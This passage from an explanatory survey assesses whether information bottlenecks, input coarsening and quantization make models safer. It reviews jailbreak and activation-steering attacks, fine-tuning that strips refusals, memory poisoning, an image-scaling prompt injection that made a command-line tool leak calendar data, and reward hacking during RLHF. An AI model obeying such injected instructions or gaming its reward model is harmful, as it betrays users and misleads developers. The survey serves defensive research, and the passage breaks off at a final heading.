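With Takahashi and colleagues' method, accuracy falls by only about 3 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, whereas the accuracy of Korshunova and colleagues' networks collapsed under stronger attacks. Takahashi and colleagues report no attack aimed specifically at their method, but the small drop suggests that most of the robustness is real.

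The bottleneck probably contributes little to this robustness, though. Takahashi and colleagues cite research which found that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation passes it on to the student. Their method also never measures I(X;Z). It replaces the penalty on information with a penalty on differences between the student's features and the teacher's, which rewards copying the teacher rather than discarding information. Larger students were also more robust. With the original one-teacher method, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.3% for a student with 1 million parameters to 53.5% for one with 21 million.

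### Fewer dimensions in a language model

The most direct use of a bottleneck in language models is to defend against attackers who can alter activations. A chat model's average activations on harmful requests differ from those on harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in activation space. In the ActAdd attack, an attacker moves activations along this direction to make the model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

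*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* argues that such directions are easier to find when the space has more dimensions. In 2025, its authors tried two ways of reducing them, each followed by a short round of fine-tuning:

- A random projection shortens the lists of numbers that one attention head uses to decide which words to look at. In Llama 2 it does this in every layer, cutting 128 numbers to 64.
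- A linear autoencoder sits after the first layer. It multiplies the activations by one matrix that halves their number and by another that restores the original length.

(The autoencoder widths here are those in the main results, while a list of settings in the appendix gives much smaller ones.)

The next table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order. A good defence refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Fine-tuning on refusals might help by itself, so the experiments included models that had the fine-tuning but no change to their structure.

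| Model version | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 97 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 99 / 1 |
| Original, under ActAdd | 3 / 100 | 41 / 62 | 11 / 91 |
| Fine-tuned as for the projection, under ActAdd | 66 / 91 | 37 / 87 | 14 / 91 |
| Projection, under ActAdd | 94 / 63 | 90 / 55 | 89 / 76 |
| Fine-tuned as for the autoencoder, under ActAdd | 55 / 99 | 0 / 75 | 8 / 98 |
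| Autoencoder, under ActAdd | 95 / 30 | 82 / 41 | 23 / 74 |

Both defences clearly helped Llama 2 and Gemma, and fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gains. In Qwen2, the projection worked but the autoencoder barely did. With the autoencoder, Qwen2 refused only 23% of harmful requests under attack, and even without an attack its refusal rate fell from 99% to 85%.

The projection made the models much worse at useful tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 24% to 2%, Gemma's from 51% to 15% and Qwen2's from 82% to 28%. Fine-tuning without the projection left Llama 2 at 22%, so the projection seems to have caused the drop. Llama 2 also became much worse at summarising conversations. With the projection, it refused 28% of harmless requests even when nobody was attacking it.

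The autoencoder did less damage to the abilities of Llama 2 and Gemma, which scored 21% and 45% on GSM8K. But Qwen2's GSM8K score fell to 28%, and its score for turning questions into database queries fell from 97 to 14. The autoencoder also gave Qwen2 only a weak defence.

The placement and size of the bottleneck mattered too. In Llama 2, the autoencoder worked best after the first layer. With the autoencoder after the last layer, the model refused only 45% of harmful requests under attack, but 97% of harmless ones. Projecting eight attention heads instead of one raised refusals of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 83% to 99% of harmless ones.

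Neither design limits information very much. The projection affects only which tokens one head attends to, so the prompt's content can still travel through the other heads and through the connections that carry activations past each layer. Everything does pass through the autoencoder, but it is wide. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15 bits. The autoencoder passes on 2,048 numbers for each token, which at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, enough to record over 2,000 tokens. Its width therefore doesn't force the network to discard any information about an ordinary prompt.

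These defences seem to change how the activations represent harmfulness. Simple linear classifiers were less able to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, especially in Llama 2 and Gemma. As the example of the two cards and the coin toss showed, information that a linear classifier can't detect can still be available to a different kind of classifier.

One attack in the experiments, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), doesn't depend on a linear direction. It searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. GCG succeeded 42% of the time against the original Llama 2, 43% against the version with the autoencoder and 53% against the version with the projection. So the autoencoder gave no protection against this attack, and the projection may have made the model more vulnerable.

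GCG wasn't designed to defeat these defences either, and the paper reports no attack that was designed to. Further fine-tuning is an obvious one to test, because anyone who can alter a model's activations usually has its weights too, and could try to train the refusals away or bypass the autoencoder.

### One bit for safety

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower code. It adds a module halfway through a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The module produces a safety bit, which is 1 if it classifies the prompt as safe and 0 if not, and other bits meant to carry the content needed for an answer.

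The module first learns to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers then train the upper half of the model to follow the bit by pairing each prompt with a helpful answer when the bit is 1 and with a stock refusal when it is 0. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, the model has to use the bit to decide which response to give.

They tested the result on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look dangerous.

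| Version | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Module sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Researchers set the bit to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Researchers set the bit to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The module refused nearly every unsafe prompt, but the number of safe prompts answered fell from 237 to 82 or 81, depending on how the module's scores were combined. One refused question was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones, so the loss on everyday requests is probably smaller. The model also got worse at other tasks, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 36.1% to 24.0%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same helpful answers lowered it only to 33.6%.

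This design probably doesn't limit information at all. During use, the model draws every bit of the code except the safety bit at random, independently of the prompt, so only the safety bit can carry information about the prompt. If the upper layers saw only the code, then by the data-processing inequality an answer could contain at most one bit of information about the prompt, which is too little to answer most questions.

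But the model does answer questions. Feng and colleagues asked it for the capital of France with ten different draws of the random bits and got the same answer every time. The content must therefore be bypassing the code. It can do so because the upper half still uses the hidden states that the lower half computed from the prompt, which makes the "bottleneck" a classifier attached to a switch.

The distinction matters when the classifier mistakenly lets an unsafe prompt through, because the model has everything it needs to answer. With the bit set to 1, it refuses only 39% of unsafe prompts. The researchers acknowledge that someone with the weights can set the bit to 1.

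The results are better but incomplete against an attacker limited to prompts. The researchers asked harmful questions from three collections in four fixed styles, and the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. However, adding a fixed piece of text to the questions in one collection succeeded about 20% of the time, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had reduced that rate to 5.8%. Feng and colleagues think the added text shifted the classifier's score.

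They report no attack that searches for text to push the score over the threshold. Such a search would be the natural adaptive attack on a system whose safety depends on one number, and the results for the fixed text suggest it might work well.

### Holding the last layer in place

Customers who fine-tune a model through its provider's service pose a different threat, because they can remove its refusals by including harmful examples in their training data. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) first tested existing defences, which try to limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights or internal representations. They found that a model could become harmful while staying within these limits. In one test, the share of its replies that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance its weights had moved stayed almost constant.

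Their own defence acts on the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model chooses its next word. Before fine-tuning, the provider records this state for a few harmful requests, called anchors. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for any change:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × average squared change in the anchors' last hidden states

In the main experiments, customers submitted up to 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Averaged over four tasks, the model gave harmful replies 70.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.7% of the time with eight anchors. Performance on the customers' tasks was about the same. On one task, a single anchor was enough to reduce the rate to about 6%.

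The constraint's effect depended on where it was applied. When the researchers applied it after layer 2, 77% of replies were harmful. The figure was still 56% after layer 30, and dropped to 6% only at layer 32, the last one. Lu and colleagues conclude that later layers can rebuild what a constraint blocks earlier. This is a problem for any bottleneck in the middle of a network that an attacker can fine-tune.

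However, their bottleneck only keeps the model's reaction to harmful requests close to what it was before fine-tuning. It doesn't limit information or remove anything from the model. The provider has to run the fine-tuning, since someone with a copy of the weights could leave out the penalty. The researchers also point out that the method doesn't address jailbreaks that use only prompts.

The experiments included attacks that raised the share of harmful examples to 30% and attacks that hid the harmful behaviour behind a trigger phrase. Against the trigger-phrase attack, the anchors reduced the rate of harmful replies to 5%, compared with 66% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the main experiments don't include training data designed to get round the anchors. The anchors fix the state from which the model starts its reply, so an attacker might try examples in which every reply opens with a refusal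 and then gives the harmful answer.

### Bottlenecks in reward models

Developers can also use a bottleneck to protect the training process from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

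*InfoRM* (2024) puts a variational bottleneck inside the reward model, and describes itself as the first work to connect information bottlenecks with RLHF. The bottleneck compresses each answer into a code meant to keep only what predicts people's preferences. A successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), found that answers that hack the reward model tend to have codes far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning.

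They measure how far by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the codes normally vary little in that direction. For a code z, with μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the normal codes, the squared distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If normal codes follow a bell curve in many dimensions, statistical theory gives the probability of a distance this large. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if that probability is below a threshold such as 1%, which would flag about 1% of normal answers by chance. They treat a rising share of flagged answers as a sign of reward hacking. They also penalize large distances during training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the bottleneck improved the trained models' win rates against the starting model, and the penalty improved them further.

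The toy problem with the weak features suggests a limit to this approach. If the people comparing answers usually preferred longer ones, then length does predict their preferences, and training encourages the bottleneck to keep it. The bottleneck can filter out details unrelated to the preference data, but it can't separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones that predict it equally well.

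Reinforcement learning is something like an adaptive attack, since it keeps adjusting the language model to whatever the reward model scores highly. This makes it a more demanding test than a fixed list of prompts. But once training includes the distance penalty, the language model learns to keep its codes close to normal, and it might do so by finding hacks that the reward model encodes like normal answers. A low share of flagged answers would then be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and developers would need a separate check, such as human judgements of the answers.

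## Does coarsening the input remove the attack?

Coarsening removes detail from the input before the network sees it, often by a simple rule such as rounding colours or rewording a prompt, whereas a bottleneck inside the network has to learn what to discard. Coarsening often stops attacks that depend on fine detail if the attacker ignores it, but attackers who allow for it have beaten nearly every image defence of this kind. Text defences have had less testing, and the results so far are not encouraging.

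### Rounding one pixel

A pixel in a greyscale image has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white), which takes 8 bits to store. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed rounding the brightness to fewer bits as a way to detect adversarial examples. To get 3 bits, its method divides the brightness by 255, multiplies by 7, rounds to a whole number and scales back up. This leaves eight levels, about 36 apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255.

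A brightness of 110 rounds to 109. If an attacker raises it by 8, to 118, it still rounds to 109, so rounding removes the change. But 127 rounds to 109 and 128 rounds to 146, so an attacker who starts at 127 can turn a change of 1 into a change of about 36.

Suppose the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 and wants the whole image brighter. If all brightness values are equally common, only 56 of the 256 values (22%) are close enough below a rounding boundary to move up a level. Each of those moves by about 36, so the average change after rounding is still about 8. Rounding concentrates the change in fewer pixels without reducing its average size. It does disrupt a pattern tuned to the unrounded image, which is why attacks designed without accounting for rounding often fail.

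Rounding also leaves a lot of information in the image. With eight levels per colour channel, a CIFAR-10 photograph still takes up 9,216 bits, far more than the 3.32 bits needed to specify one of the ten classes.

### Early success with images

JPEG compression coarsens an image by describing each small block as a mixture of broad and fine patterns, then rounding the fine ones most heavily because people hardly notice them. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compressing adversarial images often restored much of the classifier's lost accuracy when the alterations were small, but not when they were larger.

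Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, got better results by training nine extra networks, each on images compressed to a different degree. Every network classified nine compressed versions of each picture, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% under a one-step gradient attack, and from 27% to 83% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classification. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 83%, so the only apparent drawback was the extra computing time. However, the attacks targeted the original network, not the 81-vote system.

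*Feature Squeezing* tested rounding against eleven attacks. With 16 levels per colour, average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 2% to 45%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.8% to 93.1%. Replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood raised accuracy on attacked images to 77% but lowered it to 89.3% on unaltered ones. In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the coarsening, and the paper doesn't recommend either method as a defence by itself. Its main proposal is a detector that classifies both the original and the coarsened image and raises an alarm if the two predictions differ too much.

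Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. The method's developers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. At the time, 80% would have been far higher than the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

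*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) compared rounding and JPEG compression with three other methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of those three, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain. The paper reported that rounding and JPEG were weak against an attacker who had access to the network trained on coarsened images, even without access to the coarsening step. The other three methods were more effective in that test, but their accuracy on unaltered images was between 65% and 70%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

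### Attackers who expected the coarsening

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how the defense worked. At each step of their search, they checked whether the altered image would still fool the classifier after its colour values were rounded, and they restarted the search from many random points. With eight levels per colour on CIFAR-10, they succeeded on every image they tried.

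Rounding made the attack harder. The average alteration, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, rose from 0.214 to 0.945. Spread over a picture's 3,072 colour values, that is a rise from about 1 brightness level to about 4, which He and colleagues still describe as imperceptible. The true gain was probably smaller, because the average alteration was only 0.601 when they attacked the full detector, which combines rounding with smoothing. An image that gets past the detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, so their first attack probably made larger changes than it needed to.

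The following year, Athalye and colleagues attacked the other defences. They beat both rounding and JPEG by computing slopes as if the rounding step changed nothing. For thermometer encoding, they computed slopes with a gentle ramp in place of each sudden jump from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding colours | CIFAR-10 | 45% (16 levels) | 0% (8 levels) |
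| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of the five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

For the adaptive result in the first row, He and colleagues looked for the smallest alteration that worked and set no fixed limit on its size. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each defence's developers had chosen, so the whole drop in their three rows comes from a better search.

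The third row is the most instructive because it shows that adding thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained network less robust. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47% accuracy under the same size of alteration. The developers had trained the encoded network on images from an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it never learned to resist an effective one. Their own results had shown a typical symptom of gradient obfuscation, because images designed to fool a different network lowered accuracy further (to 67%) than attacks with full access to the defended network did (to 80%).

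Adding randomness to the compression did not stop attackers who knew how the defence worked. *Shield* (2018) compressed different patches of an image by randomly chosen amounts and had several networks vote on the class. It reported stopping up to 94% of attacks by outsiders and 98% of attacks by people with partial knowledge. A year later, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), by a team that included some of Shield's developers, tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Shield classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked images correctly. In 643 cases, the attacker made it choose the class it had ranked least likely for the original image. Training the networks separately from scratch lowered that success rate only from 64% to 49%.

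Stronger coarsening is not an obvious solution. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that light compression often leaves the attack in place, while heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images. As with bottlenecks, an attacker can use whatever detail the classifier needs.

### Rewording the prompt

Some attacks on language models depend on exact wording, much as adversarial images depend on exact pixel values. GCG, for instance, produces near-gibberish strings that stop working if a few characters change. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore considered simple defences that disturb the wording, including paraphrasing and retokenization.

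Paraphrasing uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, so the target model sees only the new version. *ArtPrompt* (2024), a study of jailbreaks that spell out words in ASCII art, used GPT-3.5 for this with a one-line instruction to return only a paraphrase. Developers can also paraphrase an AI agent's stored notes. *MemPoison* (2026), which plants malicious entries in an agent's long-term memory, tests a defence that rewrites both the entries before storage and the user's questions before the agent searches its memory.

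Retokenization keeps the text the same but changes how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally builds words by merging short pieces into longer ones. *ArtPrompt* drops 20% of these merges, so a word the model usually receives as one token may arrive as two or three. This removes no information, since joining the pieces recovers the original text, so it can only stop attacks that rely on a particular sequence of tokens.

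Paraphrasing a prompt discards its wording but is meant to preserve its meaning. It is therefore a poor defense against jailbreaks that work through meaning, such as a harmful request inside a story about a spy, because a good paraphrase of the story will contain the same request and the same excuse for it. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) found that paraphrasing generally made its attack less successful, by amounts that varied between models, but the attack was not designed to withstand paraphrasing.

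Semantic Smooth, a defence that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt in randomly chosen ways, such as summarising it, worked much less well when the attacker could adapt to it. Against attack prompts prepared in advance with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, it cut the success rate on a model called Vicuna from 87.5% to 20%. When PAIR could try again after each failure against the defended model, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 92% with no defence. Both results come from the developers of a rival defence, who had an interest in making Semantic Smooth look bad, but their own defence also did much worse in the second test.

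### Keeping only the words that matter

That rival method is IBProtector, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, describe as the first jailbreak defence to use the bottleneck principle. A small language model decides which tokens of a prompt to keep and replaces the rest with full stops. If X is the prompt, X_sub the shortened version and Y the right response, the aim is to minimise

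α I(X;X_sub) − I(Y;X_sub)

This is the usual bottleneck objective with the signs reversed. IBProtector should keep as few tokens as it can while preserving what the target model needs to respond properly. The target model should answer harmless questions and refuse harmful requests, so the shortened prompt should still show when a request is harmful. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, IBProtector replaces most of the gibberish around a request for advice on hurting people with full stops but leaves the request almost intact, and the target model refuses it.

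IBProtector removes the prompt's disguise but still passes the hazardous part to the model. It therefore relies on the model's own refusal training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The training objective also limits information less than the formula suggests. The small model gives each token a probability π of being kept, and training charges

π ln(π/r) + (1−π) ln((1−π)/(1−r))

for it, where r is normally 0.5. At that setting, a token that the model will certainly keep costs 1 bit (0.69 nats), but so does a token that it will certainly drop. A token with a 50% chance costs nothing. If every token in a 20-word prompt had a 50% chance, the total charge would be zero, yet about ten words would reach the target model unchanged. The charge therefore measures how deliberately the small model chooses, and it isn't an upper bound on I(X;X_sub). A second penalty discourages the model from switching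 between keeping and dropping from one word to the next, so that it keeps whole phrases.

Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector on Vicuna and Llama 2. All rows except the last give the attacker's success rate.

| Test | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with IBProtector | Llama 2 alone | Llama 2 with IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, prepared prompts | 82.5% | 1.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| PAIR, prepared prompts | 87.5% | 19.2% | 67.5% | 16.7% |
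| Three attacks not used in training | 88.6% | 18.9% | 29.0% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | 92% | 52% | 52% | 36% |
| Harmless questions answered | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

In the adaptive test (fourth row), IBProtector fails about half the time on Vicuna. It still slows the attacker, raising the average number of rounds from 6 to nearly 16. But the test allowed only 20 rounds, covered 50 requests and used a general method that IBProtector was trained on. An attacker allowed more rounds, or using an attack aimed at the small model's choices, would probably succeed more than 52% of the time.

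The defence seems to affect ordinary users little, and Liu and colleagues report that it doesn't add much time. However, the last row counts whether the model answered short trivia questions, which is a lenient measure. Replacing words with full stops could do more damage to a contract or code, where a single missing word can matter.

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Surrey, is faster and gentler. It uses a small model trained on 221,000 examples to pick out the words that express what a user really wants. One test prompt sets up a long detective story in which the AI being attacked must play a trader who never refuses a mission. SecurityLingua reduces this to a request for a plan to sell illegal goods online. It adds that summary to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to that AI, and also passes on the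 user's full prompt.

The model therefore receives everything the attacker wrote plus a hint about its meaning. This isn't strictly coarsening, because the model loses no information, but it does explain SecurityLingua's low overhead. SecurityLingua added an average of 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt. SmoothLLM, which compares the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, added about 4,260 tokens and 2 seconds (half a second if it processed the copies together). With SecurityLingua, GPT-4 refused no questions on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0.

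Across four attacks and three models, SecurityLingua lowered the average attack success rate from 35% to 1%. It helped most against an attack based on random search, whose success rate fell from 78–93% to 3–5%. These results are very good, but none of the four attacks was designed to get past SecurityLingua. An attacker who knew about it could try to write prompts that the small model summarises as something harmless. The four tests of usefulness also contain exam-style questions, which are weak evidence of how the model treats an innocent question that sounds dangerous.

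### What the October 2025 study covered

Nasr and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, retokenization, IBProtector or SecurityLingua, so the high attack success rates they reported can't be assumed to apply to these defences. The 12 defences they tested were three methods based on prompting, three that train the model on known attacks, four detectors that screen text, and two that rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

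MELON, one of the last pair, resembles the feature-squeezing detector. It runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent attempts the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Comparing two versions of an input therefore seems as fragile for text as it was for images.

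The study also gives some reason to doubt the untested defences. Many of its successful attacks were ordinary, readable sentences. One disguised a malicious task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Paraphrasing would probably preserve a message like that, and retokenization wouldn't change its wording. Human attackers tend to rely on meaning, which text coarsening tries to preserve, and they did better than the automated search. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in an online competition collectively succeeded every time.

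A prompt compressor might do better than a paraphraser because it could strip out the excuse and leave only the request. IBProtector's 52%, compared with Semantic Smooth's 86%, is weak evidence for this. Nobody should rely on a compressor until someone has attacked one as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the 12 defenses.

### How coarsening can create a weakness

Coarsening sometimes makes an attack easier. Smoothing handwritten digits over a five-by-five neighbourhood cut the size of the alteration an attacker needed by more than half, from 1.38 to 0.61, in a study by He and colleagues. Das and colleagues found that JPEG compression helped up to a point, but that attacks succeeded more often with heavier compression, perhaps because it left marks that caused the network to make errors.

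A more serious problem is that, after coarsening, the model may receive a different picture from the one a person sees. *Feature Squeezing* gives an extreme example, an image in which every pixel has a brightness of 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees plain grey, but rounding each pixel to black or white can produce any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

Many AI systems shrink large images before giving them to a model, to save computing power. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that this step could reveal instructions that were invisible at full size. Its researchers demonstrated the problem in several deployed systems, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, where a harmless-looking picture led the tool to send a user's calendar data to someone else. The tool had been set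 up to take such actions without asking the user first.

Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16. If the software calculates that pixel mainly from a few of the 16, those few determine the image the model receives, even though the user mostly sees the others. The developers of these systems did not intend the shrinking as a defence, but adding such a step as a defence carries the same risk. Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploads so that no shrinking is needed, or else showing users the image the model will receive. Showing users the model's input would also help with rewritten and compressed prompts.

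### Blurred faces

Coarsening can also protect the privacy of people in an image. A shop owner who uses a camera to count visitors doesn't need to identify them, and so might blur the images or record them at low resolution. Here the safety-relevant information A is a person's identity, and the protection can fail even if nobody tampers with the image.

A neural network may still identify a blurred face that people can't recognise, so human recognition is the wrong test of this protection, though people tend to rely on it. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed that networks trained on pixelated or blurred photographs could identify the people in them far more often than chance, even when human viewers could not. Similarly, in Das and colleagues' work on JPEG defences, networks classified heavily compressed images most accurately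 when they had trained on images compressed to the same degree. Testing blurred photographs on a recognition model trained only on sharp ones will therefore make blurring look safer than it is.

The success rate depends on how many people the model has to choose between and whether it has other pictures of them to learn from. Counting bits gives a rough idea of what is possible. Picking out one person from 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels with eight brightness levels can hold 768. Most of those bits will describe the lighting, the background and the angle of the head, but the total is about 23 times what identification needs, so low resolution doesn't guarantee that a person can't be identified.

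A much coarser image can guarantee that no recognition model could single out one person from 8 billion using that image alone. For example, a four-by-four grid of black or white pixels holds at most 16 bits, which may still be enough to tell whether a room is occupied. However, a model could conceivably use it to distinguish between the 40 people who work in an office, which takes only 5.3 bits, and a camera that records all day produces thousands of images, which together can reveal more.

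## Does lower numerical precision make a model safer?

Quantization rounds the numbers inside a model instead of the input. Companies mainly use it to save memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding discards information, but it doesn't selectively remove dangerous knowledge, and it can bring back material that developers had tried to make a model unlearn.

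### How rounding works

A quantizer takes a row or block of weights and sets the spacing between permitted values, called the step, from the largest weight in it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rule as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits and Δ is the step. If the largest weight in a row has size 0.8, the step is 0.8/128 (about 0.006) at 8 bits and 0.8/8 (0.1) at 4 bits. Suppose further training adds 0.01 to three of the four weights in such a row.

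| Weight before and after training | Stored at 8 bits | Stored at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.800, unchanged | −0.800, unchanged | −0.8, unchanged |
| 0.330, then 0.340 | 0.331, then 0.338 | 0.3, unchanged |
| 0.120, then 0.130 | 0.119, then 0.131 | 0.1, unchanged |
| 0.145, then 0.155 | 0.144, then 0.156 | 0.1, then 0.2 |

At 8 bits, the change is bigger than the step, so it always alters the stored value. At 4 bits, it alters only weights within 0.01 of a rounding boundary. If the weights are evenly spread, that is about one in ten, and each of those jumps by 0.1. As with rounded pixels, the average change stays about the same, but a few large jumps can approximate many small adjustments poorly.

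### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They trained small models on made-up biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the data contained and could calculate how many each model had learned. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, even after training on each fact 1,000 times. Rounding the trained models' parameters to 8 bits barely changed their capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

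If the same figure holds for larger models, an 8-billion-parameter model could store about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. The information needed for a particular harm might take up far less. A thousand-page technical manual has about 3 million characters, which is about 3 million bits at roughly one bit of information per character of English. Even if rounding left the model with a quarter of its capacity, the manual would take up less than a thousandth of what remained.

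The rounding rule depends only on the size of the weights, so any effect specific to hazardous facts would be accidental. Rounding might still remove dangerous knowledge before everyday facts if dangerous knowledge is rarer in the training data and the model stores it less robustly. But most specialist knowledge is rare, so rounding could also remove knowledge that doctors and engineers want from a model.

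A 4-bit weight could in principle hold twice the 2 bits that these models store per weight, so a lack of space doesn't explain the loss at 4 bits either. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training, so that the model can adapt to it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tried this with models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters, giving each one more facts than it could store. The table shows each low-precision model's capacity as a share of the same model's capacity at 16 bits. A ternary weight can take only three values.

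| Precision during training | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row might look like a way to build the capable but ignorant kind of system Drexler wanted. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model had one-eleventh the capacity of the 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 1.6 times as high.

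However, the low capacity came largely from how the researchers trained the models. Normally, the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls gradually. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar kept it high until the last tenth of training, the capacity of the ternary models rose 2.7 times at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times at 50 million, reaching about a quarter of 16-bit capacity at both sizes. A developer who relied on low precision to keep knowledge out of a model could lose much of that protection by making a routine change to the training schedule.

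The capacity score also overstates how many facts disappeared. It sums surprisal (how improbable the correct answer was under the model) over all six facts about a person, so a very confident wrong answer to one question can cancel out the facts the model can still recall. In the collapsed 25-million-parameter models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined, the whole increase in surprisal came from the month of birth, which even the 16-bit models could only guess. The models could still recall people's universities and home cities. Safety depends on whether someone can still get a particular fact out of the model, and a low capacity score doesn't rule that out.

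Rounding a finished model to fewer than 4 bits removes knowledge. The methods Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested left no measurable capacity, but a model in that state isn't much use for other tasks.

### Does memorization fall faster than ability?

Low precision would still help if it removed memorized text faster than it removed useful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report scores for two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained further on the Harry Potter novels and a related fan wiki, and the other on BBC news articles. The scores measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct text, up to a maximum of 100.

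| Test | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing passages from the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Answering questions about the fan wiki | 66.9 | 65.7 | 50.5 |
| Continuing passages from news articles | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Answering questions about other news articles | 55.2 | 54.1 | 48.2 |

At 4 bits, the first model lost a quarter of its score on the fan wiki but only 15% of its score for reciting the novels. The news model lost 41% of its recitation score but only 13% of its score on the questions.

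The news figures are also uncertain. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same recitation test in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* and got 57 both at full precision and at 8 bits, so the big drop at 8 bits may not be real. These results show no consistent sign that rounding removes memorized text first, and a model that can recite the books 85% as well as before has forgotten little of them.

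### How rounding can undo unlearning

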